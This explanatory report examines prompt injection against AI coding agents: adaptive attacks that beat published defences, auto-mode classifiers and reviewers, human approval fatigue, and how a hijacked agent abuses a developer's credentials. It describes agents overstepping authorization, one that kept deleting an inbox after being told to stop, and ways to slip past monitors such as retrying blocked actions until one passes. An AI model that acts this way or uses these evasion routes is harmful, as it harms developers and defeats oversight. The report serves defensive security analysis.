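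Attack success rates rose from as low as 1% to above 95% against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and from 2% to 96% against Meta SecAlign. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case the researchers tried. Three of the four filters, including Google's Model Armor, let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

Another defence, MELON, runs the agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarize the tool results. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, MELON treats them as caused by the outside text. The automated attack beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how it worked. When given that information, the attack produced texts that took effect only on the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

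Defences score better on fixed tests partly because their developers often know the attacks on the list and may have trained the defence on similar ones. These tests also measure average performance across the list, but a real attacker needs only one text that works. If a defence stops 98 of 100 known attacks, the attacker can start from the other two.

An automated search does not necessarily find the best attack. On a selection of the test scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them, so a defence that survives an automated adaptive test may still fail against a patient human attacker.

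The researchers gave their attackers a lot of help. They assumed ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much computing that would take. They also gave the automated attacks access to a filter's confidence scores, feedback that someone attacking a stranger's agent normally doesn't get from the victim. But coding agents are commercial products, so an attacker can buy the same one, practise on their own computer until a text works, and then post that text where the victim's agent will read it. The adaptive results are therefore the better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

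Training and filters are still useful. Nasr and colleagues note that filters can block unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what an ordinary developer faces. They add that, in image recognition, training has produced meaningful resistance only when it generated new attacks as it went, instead of using a fixed set.

### Where the 85% claim comes from

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, a January 2026 review of 78 studies by Maloyan and Namiot, reports that success rates against state-of-the-art defences "exceed 85%" when attackers adapt. This finding is widely repeated as a broader claim that every coding agent falls to adaptive attacks more than 85% of the time, but the review's statement is about defences, not every agent.

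Maloyan and Namiot ran no experiments. They took their rates mainly from the study by Nasr and colleagues, MCPSecBench, and IDEsaster. IDEsaster is a collection of more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI coding tools. It shows that the flaws exist but does not give the rate at which agents obey injected text.

Nasr and colleagues did not test any coding agents. For prompt injection they used AgentDojo and some simpler tests, such as getting a model to sort messages into spam and normal mail when the user had asked for something else. Two of the 12 defences were aimed mainly at jailbreaking rather than prompt injection. The rates they report are for defences that other researchers had published, mostly as additions to a model, rather than for complete products such as Claude Code or Cursor. They warn that their results may not be comparable between defences.

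The review's MCPSecBench figure of more than 85% is the share of attack types that compromised at least one platform, so a type that worked only on Cursor would count. In the February 2026 version of the paper, all 17 types succeeded at least once on at least one of the three platforms, but success rates on individual platforms were often well below 100%. Direct prompt injection, for example, succeeded in every run on Cursor, in 26.7% of runs on GPT-4.1 and in none on Claude Desktop. Several of the 17 types, such as intercepting network traffic, do not involve misleading the model.

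The review also misreports some of its sources. It gives 89% for PIGuard, where Nasr and colleagues found 71%, and 78% for Model Armor, where they found more than 90%. It also credits them with results for two defences outside the 12 they tested. In "Your AI, My Shell", 84% and 41% are the highest and lowest rates across editors, models and projects, but the review presents them as the rates for sending data out and keeping access, which it describes as the most and least successful kinds of attack. Sending data out had the lowest rate of any category.

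The 85% claim is therefore unsupported for coding agents. The review also contradicts it, since its table of adaptive results includes two rates below 85%, and it rates Claude Code's overall vulnerability as low and Cursor's as critical. The underlying experiments do support distrusting a near-zero rate measured with a fixed list of attacks. The 85% that Tenet Security reported for its false error reports, described earlier, is a separate figure that comes from Tenet's own tests.

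### The newest figures

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 compares several companies' models by the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Schneier (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
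| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

A single injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. The figures are comparable because they come from the same benchmark, built by the security firm Gray Swan, but Anthropic published the comparison and has an interest in the result. The benchmark tests prompt injection in general, so it doesn't show how either model behaves in a coding agent with terminal access. Anthropic and OpenAI now have newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which the comparison doesn't include.

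The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* reports another result from the same card, a 0% attack success rate in 129 tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent. A coding agent reads different material and has more dangerous tools, so the Opus 4.6 result mentioned above, no successes in 200 attempts at coding, is more relevant here. Anthropic lists coding among its tests with adaptive attackers, which makes this result stronger evidence than a zero against a fixed list of attacks. Even so, if the 200 attempts were independent, attacks with a true success rate of 1.5% would still have about a one in twenty chance of failing every time.

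The LivePI benchmark provides a comparison that did not come from a model's developer. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), a page that tracks benchmark results, lists rates from May 2026 of 10.7% for Opus 4.6, 16.6% for Kimi K2.5, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.8% for GLM-5 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. As in Anthropic's table, a Claude model does best and OpenAI's does considerably worse. The rates can't be compared with Anthropic's, because the attacks and the number of tries differ. Opus 4.6, for example, scores 10.7% here but 0% in Anthropic's coding test.

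Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls*. Gray Swan built that benchmark too, but Anthropic calls it an "Agent Red Teaming" benchmark for tool use, which appears to be a different test from the one in the Opus 5 comparison. A fair measure of improvement is therefore the drop from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, not the drop from Opus 4.5's 33.6%.

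An independent experiment in August 2026 gave a much worse result. In *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) got the agent to run untrusted code from the internet in 6 of 10 trials, although an approval classifier was checking its actions. With only ten trials, the true rate for that attack could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and the result comes from one person testing one setup.

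This does not contradict the 0.2% in Anthropic's system card, because a benchmark averages over many attacks, most of which fail, while veganmosfet repeated one that worked. The benchmark is a reasonable guide to how a model compares with its rivals, but a poor measure of the danger from an attacker who has already found a working text. That danger depends on how often the particular text succeeds.

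### What repetition does to a low rate

Even a 1% success rate per attack can create a high risk when an agent meets many attacks. If each attack succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* attacks fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 200, this is about 87%.

| Success rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 50 exposures | 200 exposures |
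|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Lowering the rate at which agents obey injected instructions helps. At 1%, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 69 exposures, and at 0.2% this takes about 347. But at any rate above zero, the chance of a successful attack keeps growing with more exposures, and one success may be enough to expose a developer's credentials.

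Real exposures are not independent, however. For Opus 4.5, where one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, but the measured rates in the benchmark were 33.6% and 63%. Attacks probably succeed within a few attempts for some combinations of task and attack goal, and fail for others however often the attacker tries.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that one setup in a hundred always obeys a certain injection and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, and an attacker who tries the injection 200 times against a randomly chosen setup still has only a 1% chance of succeeding, because that setup responds the same way every time. If every setup had an independent 1% chance of obeying on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 87%. Most real cases should fall between these two.

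The formula can also underestimate the danger because it assumes that *p* stays the same, but an attacker who learns from each failure can raise it. Many developers also run the same model in the same program, so a text that works on one machine will probably work on others. Attacks then succeed in clusters, with long periods without a success followed by one text that affects many people at once.

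Finally, *n* counts only hostile exposures, not everything the agent reads. An agent may read 20,000 files, web pages and error messages in a month. If one in 10,000 were hostile, *n* would be 2, and at a rate of 1% the chance of at least one success would be about 2%. Setting *n* to 20,000 would wrongly put that chance at almost 100%. The value of *n* may be close to zero for an agent that works only on a company's private code, but if an agent answers every new issue on a public project, an attacker can largely control *n* by opening as many issues as the site allows.

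## What changes when nobody is watching?

Whether an injected instruction takes effect depends partly on who or what checks the agent's actions before they run. A developer can approve each action personally, use an approval classifier, turn off approval prompts, or run the agent in headless mode, where nobody can answer them.

### Four arrangements

In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the program asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The agent waits if the person is away, and the person can decline a command that results from an injected instruction. A refusal covers only that command, so the agent may try another way to get the same result. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that tools let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

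Claude Code's approval classifier runs in a setting called auto mode. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

Switching off permission prompts removes review by both the person and the classifier. Anthropic warns that this setting offers "no protection against prompt injection" and advises using it only in isolated environments. Rules that forbid particular actions still apply. A command to delete the home folder still brings up a prompt in the terminal, and the program blocks the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes. These checks mostly help with accidents. A command that reads an access token and sends it to a stranger runs immediately unless a sandbox or one of the user's own rules stops it.

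A developer can combine headless mode with any of these settings. From version 2.1.302, Claude Code starts headless runs in Manual mode by default and denies every action that would need a person's approval, so a default headless run is stricter than a supervised one. But an agent can't test its code without running commands, so the operator may approve some commands in advance, choose auto mode or switch the prompts off. The risk depends mostly on that choice, although a CI runner also lacks the trust dialog described earlier.

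| Arrangement | What an injected instruction must get past | What happens after a block |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | The person's reading of the command | The person redirects the agent, or it tries something else |
| Auto mode | A scan of incoming text, then a classifier | The agent tries another way, and repeated blocks bring back the prompts |
| Prompts off | The model's own resistance, a few fixed checks and any sandbox | Blocks are rare |
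| Headless, default settings | Automatic denial of anything that needs approval | The agent continues without the action |
| Headless, auto mode | A scan of incoming text, then a classifier | The agent continues, however many blocks there are |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier design that ended a headless run after repeated blocks. As the last row shows, the run now continues. This suits long jobs, because a few mistaken blocks no longer waste a night's work, but a hijacked agent can also keep proposing variations of a blocked action until the classifier allows one.

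### Why people approve nearly everything

Manual approval depends on somebody staying at the screen and reading the approval prompts. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 partly because frequent prompts prevent a developer from starting a large task and walking away.

Developers who stay at the keyboard approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover every command that starts with an interpreter such as Python, which is close to approving everything, since a Python script can do almost anything the user can.

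OpenAI found similar habits in its internal use of Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users allowed all commands beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with no sandbox or approvals.

The approval prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file damage by agents. In 80 of them the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

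An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, and fatigue can't explain that. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which is more telling, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

### Anthropic's August 2026 study

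Anthropic tested human attention directly and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran either way, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode.

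The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The testers' block rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Adding a human check to the classifier would have made little difference. The testers blocked six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89% to 89.6%. That gain would hardly justify hundreds of interruptions if people approved commands as these testers did.

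### Does human review really add so little?

The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that people who click through a long series of routine prompts miss most of the obviously dangerous commands. With 1,053 participants, the result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is hard to apply to developers who face real attacks.

Anthropic designed the study, sells the product and was about to make auto mode the default. It also says auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the classifier. The numbers may still be right, but no independent group seems to have repeated the experiment.

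The testers were not working in their own codebases. A developer whose production database is at risk has more reason to read a command that mentions it, and is more likely to know that the command doesn't belong in the task. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than a tired developer would be. Working in someone else's codebase probably had the larger effect, but the study can't confirm this.

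The decline over a session may also have two causes. The obvious one is fatigue. The other is that testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest and read least, in which case some of the decline comes from differences between testers. In its account, Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command was placed at random.

The study's planted commands also differ from an injection attack because a careful reader could recognize them as dangerous. An attacker can choose a command that looks like part of the job, as Tenet Security did with its false error reports. People would probably do even worse against a command like that, and the classifier might too. So neither the 13.6% nor the 89% is an estimate of how many injection attacks would fail.

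*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a different result. In the experiment, 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some relied on a model, and some wrote standing rules. The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than individual approval did, and 14.5 points fewer than the model did, which means individual approval blocked about 5.6 points more than the model. The first two estimates have wide margins of error, so people may not have done better than the model, but they clearly did not do six times worse.

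The two experiments are compatible. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, so they had good reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to a coding session. Human review may work much better when there are few prompts and each one is important. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

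Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But developers chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the auto mode figure would be lower if the monitoring flagged harmless sessions more readily in that mode.

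### How auto mode works

Auto mode checks both the text the agent receives and the actions it takes. To check the text, a program on Anthropic's servers scans the results of tool calls, such as web pages and command output, before the agent reads them. If something looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the program adds a warning to the text. The agent still receives the text, so this check depends on the model acting on the warning.

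The second check is the approval classifier. Many actions never reach it, because Claude Code allows most reading and most edits inside the project folder without review. In the published design, the classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with a bias towards blocking. If the result is to block, the classifier runs again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most false alarms.

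The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action, and the results because hostile text usually arrives in them. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to upload the project's passwords to an unfamiliar address, the classifier receives the upload call but not the file. It can block the call because the user didn't ask for the passwords to be uploaded.

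An attacker who can put text in CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file, may still be able to influence both the agent and the classifier, because the classifier reads that file too. The classifier also has trouble distinguishing a harmful setup step from a necessary one, because it isn't shown where the agent got the idea for the step.

By default, auto mode blocks actions such as downloading and running code from the internet, sending sensitive data out, and printing a live credential. It lets the agent install packages the project already lists as dependencies and push code to most branches of the repository it is working in. These permissions make ordinary work possible, but a listed package may be malicious.

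### How often auto mode is wrong

Published tests of auto mode give very different error rates, because they use different kinds of dangerous action.

| Test | Size | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions from real sessions at Anthropic | 52 actions | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% |
| Commands from the August study | 1,053 commands | 11% |
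| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 253 actions that changed something | 81% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorized, for example by using a credential it happened to find. The 17% is about nine of 52 such actions, though it is often quoted as auto mode's general error rate. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out anything that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later.

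In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request has not agreed to have its history overwritten. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. These misses come from a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, so the current miss rate may be different.

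The false alarm rate was much lower. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Relying on the quick first answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of them but missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions. Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce interruptions.

The 81% comes from an independent test in April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear scope or risk. In 36.8% of the actions that changed something, the agent edited files inside the project, so the classifier never reviewed them. Even among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues note that their results on unusually difficult tasks don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Their more useful finding is that an agent can often edit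 a file to achieve the same result as a command that the classifier would have reviewed.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether injection attacks succeed from start to finish, which none of the tests in the table measures. Trajectory Labs tried 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5 in auto mode.

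However, with all prompts and checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Because the models resisted nearly every attack on their own, the test provides very little evidence of how much auto mode adds. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. The experiment by veganmosfet described earlier suggests that an attacker who adapts to the current model and classifier may do better.

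Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that a classifier is better than constant approval requests but asks for more independent confirmation of the injection results. He imagines a malicious package with instructions to download model files, using a tool that steals data, before running the tests. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this. His doubt seems reasonable, since the download looks like an ordinary setup step for tests the user did request.

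Anthropic has also used outside attacks to improve the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks included some Anthropic had never seen, which suggests the improvement was more than memorization.

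### How Codex differs

OpenAI's Codex relies first on a sandbox and asks for approval mainly before acting outside it. By default, commands on a developer's machine can write only to the project and temporary folders and have no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of mid-2026. Within those limits, Codex edits files and runs commands without asking. Claude Code has a comparable sandbox for commands, but it is set separately from the permission mode.

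This default blocks the most direct way for an injected instruction to send a secret out, even if the developer approves everything that happens inside the sandbox. The instruction can still damage the project without triggering an approval prompt. It could also get the agent to request network access for a plausible reason, and a tired person would again have to decide whether to allow it.

The developer can replace that person with a reviewer agent (Auto-review), which handles only requests to go beyond the sandbox or call a tool that needs approval. In an example that OpenAI based on its internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer checked the other 720 and denied seven. The agent whose actions were denied found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

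OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that can see tool output, which Anthropic's classifier cannot. Seeing this output helps the reviewer identify the reason for an agent's action, but it also exposes the reviewer to the attacker's text. Codex stops the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. This is safer than letting a hijacked agent try indefinitely, but it will sometimes end a legitimate overnight job.

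In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer blocked 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that followed injected instructions to run remote code, expose secrets or upload data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. OpenAI says most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block. Its testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer.

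The Trajectory Labs test was less favourable. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for all of the difference. Anthropic paid for the comparison and published it shortly after OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review.

A Codex user can also turn off approval requests but keep the sandbox. For automated jobs, OpenAI suggests a setting in which the agent can only read files and never asks for approval. The option that removes both the sandbox and the approval requests is comparable to switching off Claude Code's prompts, and OpenAI recommends against it.

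### Noticing an attack after it has started

Approval is meant to prevent a harmful action, but a person at the screen may also detect one that has already happened. A developer who approves every prompt might still wonder why an agent that should be fixing a test is searching the whole disk. The developer can then stop the run, disconnect the machine and revoke any exposed credentials.

Anthropic's August study could not measure whether people notice an attack after approving it. It recorded only whether the tester approved the dangerous command, so a tester who approved it and became suspicious a minute later still counted as a miss. Nothing dangerous ran, so there was also no strange output to notice. The study therefore shows that people are poor at preventing attacks under those conditions, but not that their presence is useless.

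A supervisor can also miss an attack, especially one designed to look like ordinary work. The 0DIN and NVIDIA attacks described earlier gave the developer little to notice. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can see and review, and know much less about what happens out of view.

A supervisor who notices a problem may still be unable to stop it. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. This was an accident, not an attack, but it shows that a supervisor needs a way to halt the program that doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

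How much a supervisor's presence helps depends on how long the attack takes. Copying an access token takes seconds, so a developer who is watching will rarely stop it in time but can cancel the token soon afterwards. If the theft happens at 11 p.m. and the developer returns at 8 a.m., the attacker may have nine hours to use the token. The delay helps an attacker even more if the attack uses the developer's logged-in sessions on the machine, because it works only while the agent or another program the attacker controls keeps running. Anthropic reports that Nuro already has research agents working through the night in auto mode.

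No published study seems to compare how quickly people detect a hijacked agent with and without a supervisor present. The nearest data come from Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users do this more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

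This suggests that some experienced users stop approving individual actions and watch the agent's general progress instead. If so, leaving the agent alone overnight removes a form of supervision they use. But people interrupt for many reasons, such as a poor design choice, and the figures don't show how many interruptions stopped anything harmful or how long they took.

Software can do some of the monitoring in a person's absence. Codex can send a record of approval decisions and tool results to a monitoring system, which could alert somebody during the night, but this feature is off by default. Without such an alert, the developer may have no chance to notice a problem until the next morning's code review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* warns that an action's effects may never appear in the resulting code. The developer could therefore review a correct bug fix and have no reason to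 suspect that the agent had also sent out an access token.

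## What can a hijacked agent do with a developer's credentials?

A hijacked agent can use every credential that its user's account can use, so the harm it can do depends largely on what the developer keeps on the machine. Rozen (2026), in *How Far Can Prompt Injection Reach in Agentic Coding Assistants?*, adds that whoever set up the machine usually fixed the limit on that harm weeks before the attack. Rozen runs ARMO, which sells monitoring for AI agents, but the observation doesn't depend on using its product.

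### What a developer's machine holds

The table gives typical values. A company can set stricter ones.

| Credential | What it opens | How long it lasts | Second factor on a live session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository token | Private code, often with permission to change it and start builds | From eight hours to no fixed end | None |
| SSH key | Servers and repositories that accept the key | Until somebody removes it | Usually none, though some hardware keys need a touch |
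| Cloud session | Storage, databases and servers that the developer's role covers | Usually hours, but a stored access key may have no end date | Usually at login only |
| Package-publishing token | New versions of the developer's packages | On npm, two hours for a login and up to 90 days for a token | On npm, at each publication, unless the token bypasses it |
| Secrets in environment files | Databases, payment services, AI services | Until somebody changes them | Almost never |
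| Browser session | Any site where the developer is signed in | Hours to weeks, depending on the site | At login, and on some sites again before sensitive changes |
| The agent's own login | The developer's AI account and any services connected to it | Depends on the product | At login only |

A second factor, such as a code from a phone, mostly protects login. The service then issues a session credential, and any program that holds it can access the account without another check. After login, the second factor helps only if the service requires it again before a particular action.

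GitHub's tokens last for very different lengths of time, according to its *Token expiration and revocation*. GitHub recommends but does not require an expiry date for personal access tokens, which developers create for use in scripts. A token without one lasts until somebody revokes it or it goes unused for a year. Tokens that a GitHub App obtains on a user's behalf expire after eight hours by default, although a separate refresh token can renew them.

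GitHub's command-line tool, which coding agents often call, has its own login token. According to GitHub's *gh auth login*, the tool keeps the token in the operating system's credential store, or in a plain text file if it can't use the store. The store protects the token from somebody who only copies files, but it does little to protect it from an agent that runs the tool. The easiest way to log in gives the agent broad access, because the token's minimum permissions include access to private repositories and, according to GitHub's *gh auth refresh*, a user cannot remove them. A developer can supply a narrower token instead, but GitHub warns that this may cause confusing behaviour.

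An npm login now lasts two hours, and npm still requires a second factor to publish during that time, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). A hijacked agent could prepare a malicious release in such a session, but it would need the developer's help to publish it.

Automated jobs can't respond to a request for a second factor, so npm also offers tokens that bypass it. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced a 90-day limit on new tokens that can publish, which previously had no maximum lifetime. Since July 2026, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), the bypass tokens can no longer create new tokens or add maintainers. GitHub aims to end direct publishing with them in January 2027. Until then, an agent that finds one on a developer's laptop can publish immediately.

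Environment files, which hold a project's settings and often its passwords, can leak without any attacker. An agent may read such a file only to find the names of the settings, but it also reads the live secrets and may copy them into a test or configuration file that it later saves to the repository, according to a July 2026 analysis by the container software maker Docker, reported by the Japanese technology outlet @IT. In Docker's view, the basic problem is that an agent cannot switch to a more limited identity than the developer's. That is true of an agent started in the ordinary way on a laptop, but not of the cloud version of Claude Code, which uses a purpose-made credential.

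A rented development machine holds fewer personal files than a laptop, but in Rozen's comparison it typically has a repository token for the whole organization, plus anything left over from the machine's template, such as a cloud role from an old project. Moving an agent there may still reduce what it can reach, but nobody is likely to be watching it. Rozen's comparison is a general picture, not a survey, so a particular company's machines may be quite different.

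### Copying a credential and using it in place

An attacker who copies a credential can use it from another machine, even after the agent has stopped, until the credential expires or somebody revokes it. But the requests come from an unfamiliar location, which defenders can look for. After one theft of GitHub tokens, the attackers entered victims' accounts through Tor, a network that hides a user's IP address, and used a Python script that was identifiable in the logs. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, recommends searching for signs of this kind.

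A hijacked agent can use a credential through the developer's own tools, without the credential ever leaving the machine. The commands come from the developer's usual machine, user account, address and software, and GitHub or the cloud provider records them as the developer's work. A firewall that blocks unknown addresses doesn't stop them, because the developer's work requires access to these services.

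Some protections against copying credentials also fail against a hijacked agent. A hardware key that never releases its secret will still respond to the agent's requests, unless someone has to touch the key first. Credentials that expire quickly may make little difference if the developer's tools renew the login automatically.

Using credentials in place leaves some evidence. The agent's program may record its commands, and the service's log shows what changed and when. A change to the release branch at 3 a.m. would look odd from a developer who works only during the day, but not from one who regularly leaves an agent running overnight. Rozen suggests checking for pushes or publications that the task didn't call for, and for the agent opening credential files it hadn't opened before. This is sensible, but it requires somebody to know what the task was, and GitHub's log doesn't include that.

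Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes the theft of several million dollars in cryptocurrency from a company in 2025. A developer opened a malicious archive in an AI-assisted editor and eventually ran the code inside. The attackers, whom Google links to North Korea with moderate confidence, then entered the company's cloud, "likely piggybacking on authenticated sessions" and using credentials from the developer's machine. They got into one protected server by changing its second-factor setting. A second factor offers limited protection if a live session has permission to turn it off. The attackers gained this access through malware, but a hijacked agent on the developer's machine could have used the same sessions.

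### The harms, in order of reach

A leak requires the fewest permissions. An agent can read source code and secrets with ordinary file access, and Claude Code's auto mode allows most reading without review. The stolen material may include passwords for other systems, which an attacker could use to do more serious damage.

With write access, the agent can alter or delete work. Colleagues who have copies of a repository can restore deleted code fairly easily, but they can restore a deleted database only from its last backup. A subtle flaw added to the code may do more damage than either deletion, because nobody knows the code needs restoring.

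An agent can also change settings so that the attacker keeps control after the session ends. It could add the attacker's SSH key to a server, create a second token, or leave an instruction file that steers the next agent to open the project. Revoking the original credential would not undo these changes. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spread through npm packages in November 2025, could register an infected machine as a build runner. According to Security Boulevard (2025), the attacker could then send the machine commands through GitHub discussions, even after the infected packages were gone. GitHub's deletion of the affected repositories should eventually have prevented this.

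An attacker who can change code in a repository may be able to move into build and cloud systems, because the change can start a job on a CI runner. The job has the runner's permissions, which may cover production systems that the developer cannot reach directly. CI runners are also common targets themselves. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* estimates that only 23% of that worm's infections were on developers' machines.

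Publishing access can affect the most people because a release goes to everyone who installs the software. An agent with a publishing token can release a malicious version under a name that users already trust. The attack on Cline, covered later, involved stolen publishing tokens. A signing key can make a malicious release look even more genuine, as the next section explains.

An attacker can cause one of these harms without first causing the others. An agent that finds a publishing token on a laptop can go straight to publishing, without accessing the cloud or changing the project's own code.

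### One token, step by step

Suppose Maya, a developer at a small software company, has access to 40 private repositories and a public library. She keeps a GitHub token that never expires in a text file. The token gives full access to every repository, including permission to change settings and build jobs. One evening she leaves an agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported in the public library. The report contains an injected instruction, and at 11 p.m. the agent follows it and sends the token to the attacker.

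| Step | What the attacker does with the token | Which token would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Downloads the private repositories and finds a database password in one | One limited to the public library |
| Altering | Adds a flaw to a product that customers use | One limited to the public library |
| Keeping control | Adds a new access key to a private repository | One that cannot change settings |
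| Moving into the cloud | Edits a build job so that it hands over the runner's cloud credentials | One that cannot edit build jobs, if the runner also withholds credentials from unreviewed code |
| Publishing | Starts the release job, which sends customers a malicious version | One that cannot start releases |

The agent needed only to read the library and submit a proposed fix for this task. A token with just those permissions would have stopped the chain at the first step, since anyone can read a public library. The attacker could still have put something harmful in the proposed fix, but Maya could have reviewed it before accepting it.

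The condition in the fourth row matters because build jobs usually run the project's own tests. An attacker who can't edit the job may still be able to edit a test, which the runner will then execute. Restricting the token is therefore not enough if the runner exposes its cloud credentials to any submitted code.

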